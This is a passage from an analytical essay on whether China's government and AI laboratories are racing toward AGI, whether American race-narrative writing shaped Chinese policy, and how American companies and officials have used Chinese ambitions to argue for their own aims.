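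The commission's recommendation is a closer match because it was official, but it was only advice. An actual American crash programme for AGI would resemble the SDI much more closely. The 863 case suggests that such a programme could worry Chinese scientists before it produced anything, especially if other countries joined in. The three cases are weak evidence that essays alone can have that effect.

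### Programmes China was slow to match

These cases all come from a list of American efforts that a Chinese programme followed, so anyone who looks only at them will overestimate how often China responds. A fair test would start with American technology campaigns, whether or not a Chinese programme followed, and count the Chinese responses.

Human spaceflight is the best example of a long delay. The United States put its first astronaut in space in 1961 and landed people on the moon in 1969, but China's leaders did not approve a lasting crewed programme until September 1992, and China's first astronaut flew in 2003. The proposal came out of the 863 programme but stalled. According to *China Takes Another Step Forward in Space*, opponents said the money would be better spent on people whose basic needs were unmet, and that repeating what the Americans and Russians had done decades earlier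 would be politically meaningless. In 1991 senior scientists again went around the bureaucracy and appealed to Deng, who was retired but still influential.

China's leaders had been interested in space since the 1950s. Mao was impressed by the Soviet Sputnik in 1957 and ordered a Chinese satellite in May 1958, dismissing the small American one as a "chicken egg". China did not launch its own until 1970. Kulacki and Lewis blame such delays on economic and technical constraints and the political turmoil of Mao's rule. They also found that Chinese engineers wanted a place among the spacefaring nations, a motive that does not require any fear of attack. The absence of a Chinese programme can therefore mean either that the leadership isn't interested or that it lacks the means.

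Chinese leaders have also been open about choosing which foreign technologies to pursue. Wu, Han and Gong (1994), officials at China's natural science foundation, quote then-president Jiang Zemin as saying that China should pursue some frontier projects and leave others alone. He favoured projects where China had strengths or had already done substantial work, where the investment was relatively modest, and where a breakthrough could start a new industrial revolution. A missile shield would have met these criteria poorly. AGI meets most of them very well, but frontier models need enormous investment and many advanced chips, so a Chinese adviser could cite Jiang's criteria for or against a crash programme.

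## Whether China has begun to race, and what moved it

Jiang's criteria could support either side of an argument about AGI, so what the Chinese government and companies have done since 2024 is a better guide. They have done a great deal about AI, but most of it doesn't look like a race to AGI. However, the heads of several Chinese laboratories now say openly that they want AGI.

Racing here means acting mainly to reach AGI before others. Speeches alone don't qualify, nor does funding for factory robots. A company that wants AGI but is content to reach it a year after the Americans is pursuing it without racing. Motives are hard to observe, but a government that expected the winner to keep its lead permanently would probably concentrate chips and researchers in a few places, buy every good chip it could get, and keep its best models secret.

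### A term with two meanings

通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, first stressed the development of 通用人工智能 in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, an article in *People's Daily* explained the term a couple of months later by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The industry ministry then made 通用人工智能 a funding priority alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The ministry's projects were to have data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips.

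The 15th Five-Year Plan, issued in March 2026 and running to 2030, is harder to read that way. It encourages work on several kinds of AI and calls on China to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能. The next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the drafters would not have needed two terms for the same thing, so the first must now mean AGI.

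Johanna Costigan disagrees in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert comments. She still translates the term as "general-purpose" AI. She also notes that the term does not appear in the government's annual work report from the same month, and concludes that the subject was important enough for a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

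Qian's argument is good evidence that the drafters meant something beyond today's models, but it doesn't show that they meant AI as capable as people or expected it soon. The plan's wording on AGI is also weak. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes in the same collection that the plan repeatedly calls for China to "accelerate" its AI initiatives, but only to explore AGI.

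Local governments use the term even more loosely. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) cites as evidence a December 2023 contest in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general artificial intelligence", which drew more than 120 enterprises. A contest for business applications is very weak evidence about superintelligence. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is a much better example. It opened in 2020, with support from the city and two ministries, to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people.

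### The Politburo session, AI Plus and the five-year plan

Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, makes the fullest case that the Party is pursuing AGI. He thinks the Party treats it as a top-priority project and wants breakthroughs in frontier models and wide use of AI at the same time because each helps the other.

Johnson's case depends heavily on two events in 2025. In late April, Xi told a Politburo study session that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. He asked for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software that China controls. Johnson reads the speech as tacit approval of AGI as a realistic goal, because it came three months after DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model that many people considered close to the frontier. In August, the State Council issued detailed guidelines for "AI Plus", its policy of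 putting AI to practical use, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson thinks the guidelines made AGI part of China's plan for modernisation.

None of the passages he quotes from the session or the guidelines contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. He argues that they cover AGI anyway, because the Party's phrase "new-generation AI" has included general intelligence since the 2017 plan. If that is right, almost any Chinese AI policy counts as evidence that the Party wants AGI, and it is hard to think of one that would count against it. The sceptic in a debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 took the opposite view, joking that AI Plus means "AI + literally anything but AGI."

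Qian has better evidence that the idea reached China's top leaders. The scholar who briefed the Politburo that April was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, respond to them and adjust as they change. Qian also finds that the five-year plan's wording closely follows ideas that Chinese AI scientists had already put forward. She adds that state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify AGI research. Some public money may therefore be paying for AGI research that the leaders never specifically asked for.

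The five-year plan treats AI as a contest. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, and quotes phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and "fierce international competition". He sees striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan. But both plans are mostly about building and spreading AI, so the resemblance supports the view that the two governments compete over AI in general, and is weak evidence that China wants to reach AGI first.

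### Money, chips and control of the laboratories

The largest sum cited by those who believe China is racing is the Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan, or about 140 billion dollars. ChinaTalk's sceptic spreads it over five years, or 28 billion dollars a year, and points out that it also covers robots, new materials and drones. The Stargate project alone planned to spend 100 billion dollars a year on computing power. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years, at the time the largest AI investment by a private Chinese company. That comes to 17.5 billion dollars a year, and Amazon and Microsoft each spent more than four times that in 2024.

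A spending gap could mean that China doesn't want to race or that it can't. ChinaTalk's believer blames export controls and says China would build huge clusters if it had the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over many small clusters, where they often sat idle. Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks to investors in May 2026, which offer the best look inside a leading Chinese laboratory, partly support both views. He complained that only a lack of computing power was stopping DeepSeek from training larger models. But the government had not taken chips from other users to give to DeepSeek.

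Beijing's limits on foreign chips are stronger evidence against a sprint. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to help its own chip industry. If Beijing had thought AGI was two years away and would decide who dominates the world, it would have bought as many H200s as it could. The limits make more sense if it expects to compete for a decade or more and fears that Washington could cut off supplies again.

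The state is centralising some computing power, though mainly to share it out better. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that the five-year plan extends a national network that sends work to underused data centres. She cites estimates that China uses about 28 percent of its cloud capacity, compared with about 60 percent in the United States. In July 2026, officials described the project as a decades-long effort to make processing power as easy to get as electric light, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The five-year plan also raises the possibility of "ultra-large" computing clusters. A national network could one day let the government direct much of the country's computing power to a single AGI project, but that is not the purpose of these plans.

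The laboratories remain separate companies. In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek sought outside money for the first time. Many people expected a state chip fund to lead the round, but Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, nearly half of the total, which the South China Morning Post said would keep him in charge. The five-year plan's approach to leading companies is close to the opposite of nationalisation. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes in the DigiChina collection that it gives them more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners, even in state-funded projects.

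China has taken one clear step towards tighter control of its AI models. In June and July 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, as The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) adds that the talks covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) concludes that China, like the United States, now treats advanced AI as a critical national asset. However, governments also protect assets that have nothing to do with AGI. And later in July, Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model openly, apparently without close official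 scrutiny.

### What Liang told investors

The transcript of Liang's remarks spread through Chinese social media in July. Huxiu, which published a copy, warned that software had transcribed the recording, that the text did not separate the speakers, and that names and numbers might be wrong. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but an institutional investor in the company told National Business Daily that it was genuine (Li and Wen, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* ["What did Liang Wenfeng talk about in a closed meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?"], 2026). TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had already reported Liang's main message on 22 May, two months before the leak.

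Liang said that DeepSeek works only on what leads to AGI, and that its products for consumers and businesses are by-products. He described progress as a staircase:

1. In 2025 models learned to reason step by step before answering.
2. In 2026 they became agents that carry out tasks.
3. Next they must learn continuously from experience, as an employee does.
4. A model that can do this could do almost everything people can, including developing its own successor. Liang called this point a singularity.
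5. Only then would AI move into robots that do housework or care for old people.

The fourth step is recursive self-improvement, and Liang was already working towards it. In quotations collected by the Chinese outlet Elsewhere, he said that the first purpose of DeepSeek's models was to help the company's own developers, because that was the fastest way to AGI. OpenBrain, the fictional American company in *AI 2027*, has the same strategy.

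In much of the rest, Liang doesn't sound like he is trying to win. He estimated that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips and was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, according to Phoenix's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of highlights. He thought that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips or 200,000 of Huawei's, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek could not buy that many even with 50 billion yuan. He also said his staff rarely worked overtime, because people can't do research under pressure.

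Phoenix's finance site paraphrased his ambition as cutting the American lead to six or even three months with a fraction of the computing power, which suggests he wanted to keep up rather than take the lead. He also promised to release his strongest model openly, and said history would leave behind anyone who tried to keep the profits of AI to themselves. Someone who expected AGI to give its owner lasting dominance probably wouldn't plan to give it away. He may have been flattering his investors, though many investors would have preferred to hear about profits.

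Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, thought that Chinese readers liked Liang's modesty and long-term ambition. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round within days of his comments on US-Chinese competition going viral. They did not report that the government had ordered the pause, and Chinese news sites went on discussing the transcript in detail. That censors allowed detailed discussion of a four-hour talk on how to build AGI suggests that Beijing did not regard AGI as a secret national project.

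### Alibaba, Zhipu and the path through robots

Alibaba is bigger and richer than DeepSeek, and its chief executive, Wu Yongming, has been bolder in public. In a September 2025 speech that later alarmed some people in Washington, he called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Seven months earlier, he had given a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, he said, so AGI that could do more than 80 percent of what people do would create the world's largest industry. He also wants many customers for Alibaba's models, which he plans to offer as an open "Android for the AI era", much as Google did with its phone software.

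Zhipu's leaders talk about AGI too. In an interview just before the company went public, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, described a model that trains itself by acting in the world. Engineers first build a "brain" that can handle language, images and judgments about physical things, then give it hands and feet. The model predicts what will happen, acts, learns from the result and changes itself.

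Qian finds versions of this loop across Chinese industry and universities, and thinks it differs from what American laboratories expect. Many Americans imagine AI that writes better AI software, which could happen very fast because it needs only chips and code. The Chinese version would be much slower because it needs robots, factories and experience of the physical world. It also suits a country with too few chips and many robot makers, and Qian suspects that part of its appeal there is the comfort of believing that chips matter less.

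Liang's staircase doesn't fit this pattern. He puts robots last, after self-improvement, and doesn't think that simulating the physical world has much to do with how intelligent AI can become. Qian accepts that China has no single path, and she noted before the leak that DeepSeek showed no clear interest in robots. But one of China's best-known laboratories is following something close to the American path, so Americans who count on the Chinese path being slow could be badly surprised.

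Other laboratories may be on the American path without describing it that way. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system, which trains on records of its own work, found more than 100 new model designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, but Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

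### Where the analysts disagree

Chan thinks Chinese companies are competing to make models efficient, get people to use them, and build them into cars, phones and robots, rather than over AGI. He sees little interest in AGI as a turning point in history, and names Liang and Wu as exceptions. ChinaTalk's editors decided for similar reasons that the sceptic had won their debate. In early 2025 they saw no AGI moonshot, no central effort to pool resources and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon.

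Some of the sceptic's evidence is now out of date. He said that no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than 3.3 billion dollars, apart from DeepSeek, whose value was a guess. By May 2026, investors expected to value DeepSeek at 45 billion dollars. ChinaTalk also thought then that AI was only one of many technologies Beijing cared about. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Matt Sheehan says AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". But he adds that Americans fit every development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders judge new evidence without starting from that story.

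Chorzempa told Thompson that, unlike most observers, he considered Chinese companies more "AGI/RSI-pilled" than their reputation suggests, meaning that they believe more in AGI and recursive self-improvement. He cited the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and other companies' comments about self-improvement on earnings calls. Liang's remarks suggest that Chorzempa is right about at least one important laboratory, and Chan's short list of exceptions now looks too short. Yet Chorzempa also calls these companies fast followers that hope to build on American work on safety and security. A fast follower wants AGI soon after someone else has it, so even his view does not mean that they are racing.

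Johnson comes closest to describing a Chinese state racing for AGI. He is right that Beijing wants both frontier research and wide use, and the five-year plan is stronger evidence for his view than anything he could cite in 2025. But he needs to explain the limits on H200 imports and the absence of a central AGI project. Qian's description of the leadership as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits the record better.

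A secret programme could change this judgment. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Irene Zhang points out that China has hidden strategic projects before, and that nobody outside the country knows with confidence how much AI computing power it has. Hiding the researchers would be harder, because China has few star AI researchers and they know one another. The newsletter's writers disagreed about what Beijing would do with its first model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Their estimates of the chance that the state would keep it in-house ranged from 10 to 45 percent.

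### *AI 2027* and the awakening that did not come

*AI 2027* put China's awakening in the middle of 2026, so its forecast can now face the facts.

| Scenario, mid-2026 | Record by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls and weak state support leave Chinese companies short of computing power | Liang blamed the shortage for nearly every difference from American companies |
| The leading Chinese company is about six months behind | Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind in May |
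| The General Secretary commits fully to an AI push | The five-year plan encourages exploration of AGI; in July Xi praised openness and stressed human control |
| The state begins to nationalise AI research | Companies remain separate, and Liang kept control of DeepSeek |
| Almost half of China's AI computing power goes to one collective | DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-class chips |
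| Construction begins on a secure mega-datacentre at a nuclear plant | Officials promoted a national grid to share computing power among many users |

The scenario got the shortage right and the political response mostly wrong. According to the summary on its website, the mega-datacentre contains millions of chips. That is at least a hundred times as many as Liang said he had. The talks about foreign access, which took place that summer, are the only event that looks like an early part of the predicted awakening.

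Kokotajlo and his co-authors could fairly argue that their forecast for China needs more time. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that the world was moving at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, China's awakening comes about 15 months after publication. At the slower pace it would take 23 to 26 months, until about March to June 2027. Their estimate measures progress in AI, not Chinese politics, but the fictional hawks in Beijing are reacting to American progress, so some delay in their response would make sense. If Chinese companies are still separate and short of chips in the summer of 2027, the slower pace will no longer explain why the forecast hasn't come true.

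### Looking for the influence of American writing

An American essay that changed Chinese policy would probably leave evidence. Officials or their advisers might cite it. Policy might change soon after the essay appeared, or include ideas found only in the essay. Beijing might also start to hide work that it had allowed companies to publish.

There is little evidence from citations. Johnson, Qian and the DigiChina contributors together cover many of the main policy documents, and they attribute none of the changes to an American essay. A systematic search of those documents and related speeches would be a better test, but it could still miss a text that officials had read and chosen not to mention, since Chinese plans rarely give their sources.

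The timing is mostly evidence against the essays having moved China. The Politburo's call to develop 通用人工智能 came more than a year before Aschenbrenner posted *Situational Awareness*. The AI Plus policy was in the government's work report in March 2024, three months before his essay. The best match is the Politburo session of April 2025, about three weeks after *AI 2027* came out. But even Johnson links that session to DeepSeek's R1, and an English-language scenario would have had to reach Chinese leaders very quickly to influence it.

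The content of the policies supports the same conclusion. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, almost the same words the national five-year plan used almost three years later. Xi was already describing AI in 2018 as a way to seize the initiative in global technological competition. The plan's talk of winning the "strategic initiative" is therefore not a reply to the American race narrative of 2024. That narrative's distinctive claim is that a short lead in AGI could become permanent, and none of the Chinese policies above adopts it. *Qiushi*'s November 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion comes closest, but that essay is about losing control of AI, not about getting it first.

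New secrecy is the most promising sign, because the talks about foreign access were new and included unreleased models. The Straits Times reports that concern about Mythos and other American models had strengthened China's efforts to protect its own. Mythos also seems to have frightened DeepSeek into taking outside money for the first time, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026).

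| Change in China | Date | Best-supported cause | Possible link to American writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo stresses 通用人工智能 | Spring 2023 | ChatGPT | Earlier than all five American texts |
| AI Plus | March 2024; guidelines in August 2025 | Economic growth and modernisation | Policy announced before the five texts |
| Alibaba's 380 billion yuan | February 2025 | DeepSeek's success and hope of profit | None known |
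| Politburo study session on AI | April 2025 | DeepSeek's success | Soon after *AI 2027*, but with older ideas |
| Five-year plan's wording on AGI | March 2026 | Ideas from Chinese scientists | Similar wording in Beijing since 2023 |
| Efforts to use scarce computing power better | March 2026 | Export controls | Indirect, through American policy |
| DeepSeek takes outside money | Spring 2026 | Mythos | None known |
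| Talks on limiting foreign access | June and July 2026 | Mythos and similar models | Company statements about the models' abilities |

The causes in the table overlap. DeepSeek's success, for example, made AGI more believable in China. The investor Allen Zhu had called people who believed in AGI "delusional". A year later, in February 2025, he credited a Chinese company, not American writing, with shifting his view, saying, "DeepSeek is almost making me believe in AGI."

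Mythos is harder to classify because the model and American statements about it arrived together. Beijing presumably learned what the model could do partly from Anthropic's own statements, which are a kind of American writing. But they described a model that existed, and anyone with access could check them. The race narrative may have made the news more alarming, since an official who already believed Americans wanted permanent dominance had more reason to worry about what they would do with Mythos. The reports on the talks and on DeepSeek's funding don't show whether anyone reasoned that way.

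Export controls have had the clearest effect on Chinese policy. Schaefer links them directly to the plan's focus on efficiency. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, says the new plan emphasizes breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technology far more than the previous one, which officials drafted before the broad chip controls and before generative AI became the main field of competition. Chan cites the controls as one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency, and Qian thinks the chip shortage makes the path through robots more attractive.

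None of the changes in the table can be traced directly to the American texts. The texts more likely influenced China indirectly, through the 2022 controls, but fear of a Chinese AGI was only one motive for the controls, so the race narrative can account for only part of their effect. So far the controls have pushed China towards cheaper models and self-sufficiency in chips, which would help in a later race but also make sense without one.

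## How Chinese statements are read back in Washington

American writing and Chinese policy can keep driving each other only if Americans also react to Chinese statements. Some Americans have treated an industrial plan or a company's sales pitch as proof that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. Some of the Americans who study China most closely have corrected these readings, but others warn against dismissing every Chinese ambition.

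### The goal for 2030

Americans have been quoting one passage of the State Council's 2017 AI plan for almost a decade. It says that by 2030 China's AI "theories, technologies, and applications should achieve world-leading levels," in the translation that Obsolete reproduces. The passage also mentions an intelligent economy and society, and elsewhere the plan promises better AI laws and ethical norms. The 2030 goal does not mention AI as capable as people.

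Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic describing a contest at least as important as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021, Responsible Statecraft recounts, a national commission under Eric Schmidt predicted that without action the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China "in the next decade". China had set about the same date for its own success.

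OpenAI was still using the date in 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes its advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan, where it warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". "Overtake" is a fair word, since the Chinese plan aimed for China to lead the world. But because OpenAI's stated purpose is to build AGI, a reader of its filing could easily assume the 2030 deadline was for AGI, when it was for Chinese industry.

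Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, compared the plan's industrial target of 1 trillion yuan, which he converted to about 190 billion dollars, with market forecasts. A forecast for 2030 put the American AI market at 224 billion dollars and the world market at 827 billion, so China could hit its target and still have a smaller industry than the United States. Lovely took this as a sign of normal industrial growth. But market size is a poor guide to who leads in research, and wanting to be the world's main centre of AI innovation goes beyond normal growth.

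The plan does contain the term 通用人工智能. Johnson quotes a line that lists "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among the subjects of new-generation AI. Later in the article he writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term, which his own quotation contradicts. The line shows that the drafters considered general AI worth basic research, but it doesn't make general AI the goal for 2030.

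### Lovely's audit of the commission

On the day the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission released its 2024 report, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's recommendation did not make that claim. Reuters identified Helberg as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to armed forces. He later became an under secretary of state.

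Lovely went through the report that day looking for evidence. It had 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. He found little on China's intentions beyond summaries of its wish for an AI industry that could withstand American restrictions. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as references to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a "closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge had checked the text, though they have no bearing on what China wants.

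Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The comparison assumes that Helberg was wrong, which Lovely's audit could not establish. Lovely wrote that he was not ruling out that China was rushing to build AGI. He showed that the commission had published no evidence that it was.

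Two commissioners defended the recommendation to Axios in early 2025. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea, said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone thought. Randall Schriver said he worried more about complacency while China "surged ahead", and thought DeepSeek's success had made the timing helpful.

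Kuiken's argument is a reasonable case for insurance, but it justifies acting without evidence, so it can't support Helberg's statement that China was already racing. Nothing China does could weaken the argument either, because a surprise might always follow a quiet year in Beijing.

*Two Loops*, a commission staff paper published in March (Luong 2026), defined China's "general AI" separately from AGI, a distinction Helberg had not made. It also described a Chinese strategy that does not depend on a single breakthrough model.

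The commission's requests to Congress have changed too, and it now pays less attention to AGI as the goal of the race. In 2025 it wanted a large national initiative on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is about China's bid to control every layer of the industry, "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's summary of the 2026 recommendations lists security reviews for some uses of Chinese open models and new conditions on chip exports, but no crash programme for AGI. The commission still describes a race, though, and even Luong begins with two countries "locked in a contest" over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades.

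### Alibaba's road to superintelligence

On 24 September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gave a 23-minute speech in Hangzhou titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". In the transcript published with Afra in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, he described AI that first learns from people, then assists them, and finally surpasses them by studying raw data from the world and improving its own models. He said this would need enormous infrastructure, which Alibaba's cloud business would provide. He did not mention a race with the United States or the Chinese government's plans.

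NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* presented the speech, a company's keynote, as a sign of a shift in "China's approach" to AI. A week after the speech, Johnson went further and cited it, along with DeepSeek's R1 model, as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary."

Johnson justifies this by arguing that the Chinese state sets the direction and expects companies such as Alibaba to deliver the breakthroughs. Chinese executives do have to watch what they say. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators in 2020, the authorities halted a huge share sale by its sister company Ant. Afra writes that big technology companies then stopped offering grand visions of the future. Wu therefore probably expected officials to tolerate a speech about superintelligence, but they tolerate many things that are not state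 policy.

Translation adds to the confusion. Johnson also cites a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry discussed "general large models" (通用大模型), and concludes from it that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. The Chinese term ordinarily means general-purpose models, not AGI.

People who follow Chinese companies offered NBC a simpler explanation of Wu's speech. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk said his vision of superintelligence was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Matt Sheehan found the grandiose goal notable but said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services." Alibaba's shares soared after the speech. Alibaba's models were far behind in scale. According to Luong, xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much computing power in training as Alibaba's largest model of 2025.

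NBC quoted analysts on the speech but did not report that any official had changed a policy because of it, so the speech may have had little effect in Washington. Congress has also heard the opposing view from Chan, who told the House committee on competition with China in April 2026 that China is mostly competing in AI races other than the one to AGI.

People in Washington still attribute Chinese companies' decisions to the state, though the excitement about Wu has passed. In a joint report on Chinese AI models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the release of open-weight models "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". The state does support open models, as Luong also reports. But months earlier, the commerce ministry had been discussing with Alibaba and others whether to limit foreign access to their best models. Those talks could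 have been the next step in a plan to make foreigners dependent, or officials could have been reacting to choices the companies had already made.

### The opposite mistake

Helen Toner, then head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told NBC that it was wrong to think China cared only about applications, because some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence. Evidence since then supports her. The five-year plan encourages work towards AGI, and Liang Wenfeng told his investors that DeepSeek works almost entirely on AGI.

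A careful translation can also make a reader complacent. Luong's footnote on 通用人工智能 cites CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, a 2022 study meant to monitor China's work on general AI. The study proposes that advanced AI may take forms that most people would not recognise as intelligence. If so, Chinese researchers could build something very powerful without aiming for what Americans mean by AGI. And an analyst who always translates the term as "general-purpose AI" would not notice when officials began to mean more by it.

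Sceptics sometimes apply a double standard too, dismissing a Chinese executive's talk of superintelligence as marketing but accepting another's talk of factories and customers as proof that China is pragmatic. Either kind of talk might be meant to please investors or officials. It makes more sense to check whether companies commit chips and money to what they say they are doing. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race a fiction, wrote in The Wire China only that China was "not presently racing towards AGI".

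### Who gains from the race story

American companies have cited competition with China to argue for almost everything they wanted, even when those aims conflicted. The examples below come from Transformer, the AI Now Institute, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

| Who | How China came into it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese rivals | No break-up |
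| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A Californian bill on safety tests would "let China take the lead" | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The Communist Party meant to overtake America by 2030 | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future" | Tighter export controls |
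| AMD, 2025 | American technology should spread around the world | Room to sell all but the most advanced chips |

Some of these claims turn out to be wrong. If Scale's Alexandr Wang meant all spending on AI, the opposite was true by 2025. Luong cites estimates that four American companies invested at least 350 billion dollars that year, while China's main cloud providers invested less than 40 billion. Even a much higher estimate for China was only 98 billion.

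The best evidence that self-interest drives the story comes from cases where companies did not expect an audience or did not disclose their role. Facebook's line comes from Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which a news photographer captured. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. In 2021, when Congress was considering antitrust bills, twelve former security officials warned that the bills would help China. A Politico investigation cited by AI Now found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. China was getting tougher on its own giants at the time, including Alibaba and Tencent, so it was a poor example of the advantages of leaving monopolies alone. Another case is Sam Altman's private warning to intelligence officers in 2017.

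None of this proves that the speakers disbelieved what they were saying, since people can profit from a fear they sincerely hold. The evidence of belief is better for officials. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters who spoke on background to senior members of the Biden administration. Those officials discussed ethics, misinformation and jobs in public, but in private they were "unusually blunt" that they wanted above all to keep China from winning in AI. Officials promoting a story they did not believe would more likely have put it in their speeches, although background briefings can also be used to influence coverage.

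The academics He and Heeks reached a similar conclusion when they reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war". They found that the idea came mainly from the habit of treating AI as a matter of national security, and they list the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors among the critics' objections. Funding is an unreliable guide to anyone's view. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for work at CSET and RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which has published one of the most detailed attacks on the race story.

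Self-interest explains very well why OpenAI brought up China when it asked for looser copyright rules. It explains the chip controls less well, because they cost American chipmakers sales and officials defended them in private as well as in public. A guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) thought both countries use the race to pursue other goals, Americans more so, while in China the idea is "more baked into the dynamic". If he is right, China's sense of competition may depend less on American slogans than critics of those slogans suppose.

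### The better-documented half

Americans' use of Chinese statements is much better documented than Chinese use of American writing. Company filings, testimony, advertisements and interviews show who cited Chinese ambitions and what they asked for. No comparable record shows a Chinese official using *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness* to argue for a policy. The two political systems partly explain the difference, since American companies lobby largely in public and Chinese advisers write many of their reports only for officials.

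The American records show how people used the story more clearly than they show what effect it had. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors were warning about China. But ChatGPT also came out in those years and gave the Pentagon another reason to ask for more.

A complete loop would also need a Chinese statement that responded to American writing about a race. Neither the 2017 plan nor Wu's speech was such a response, but both may contain American ideas. The plan resembles the Obama administration's reports on AI, and Afra notes that Wu borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley's way of talking about the future. Americans who saw a Chinese challenge in the plan or the speech may have been reacting partly to American ideas, but those ideas were about developing AI, not about beating China to it.

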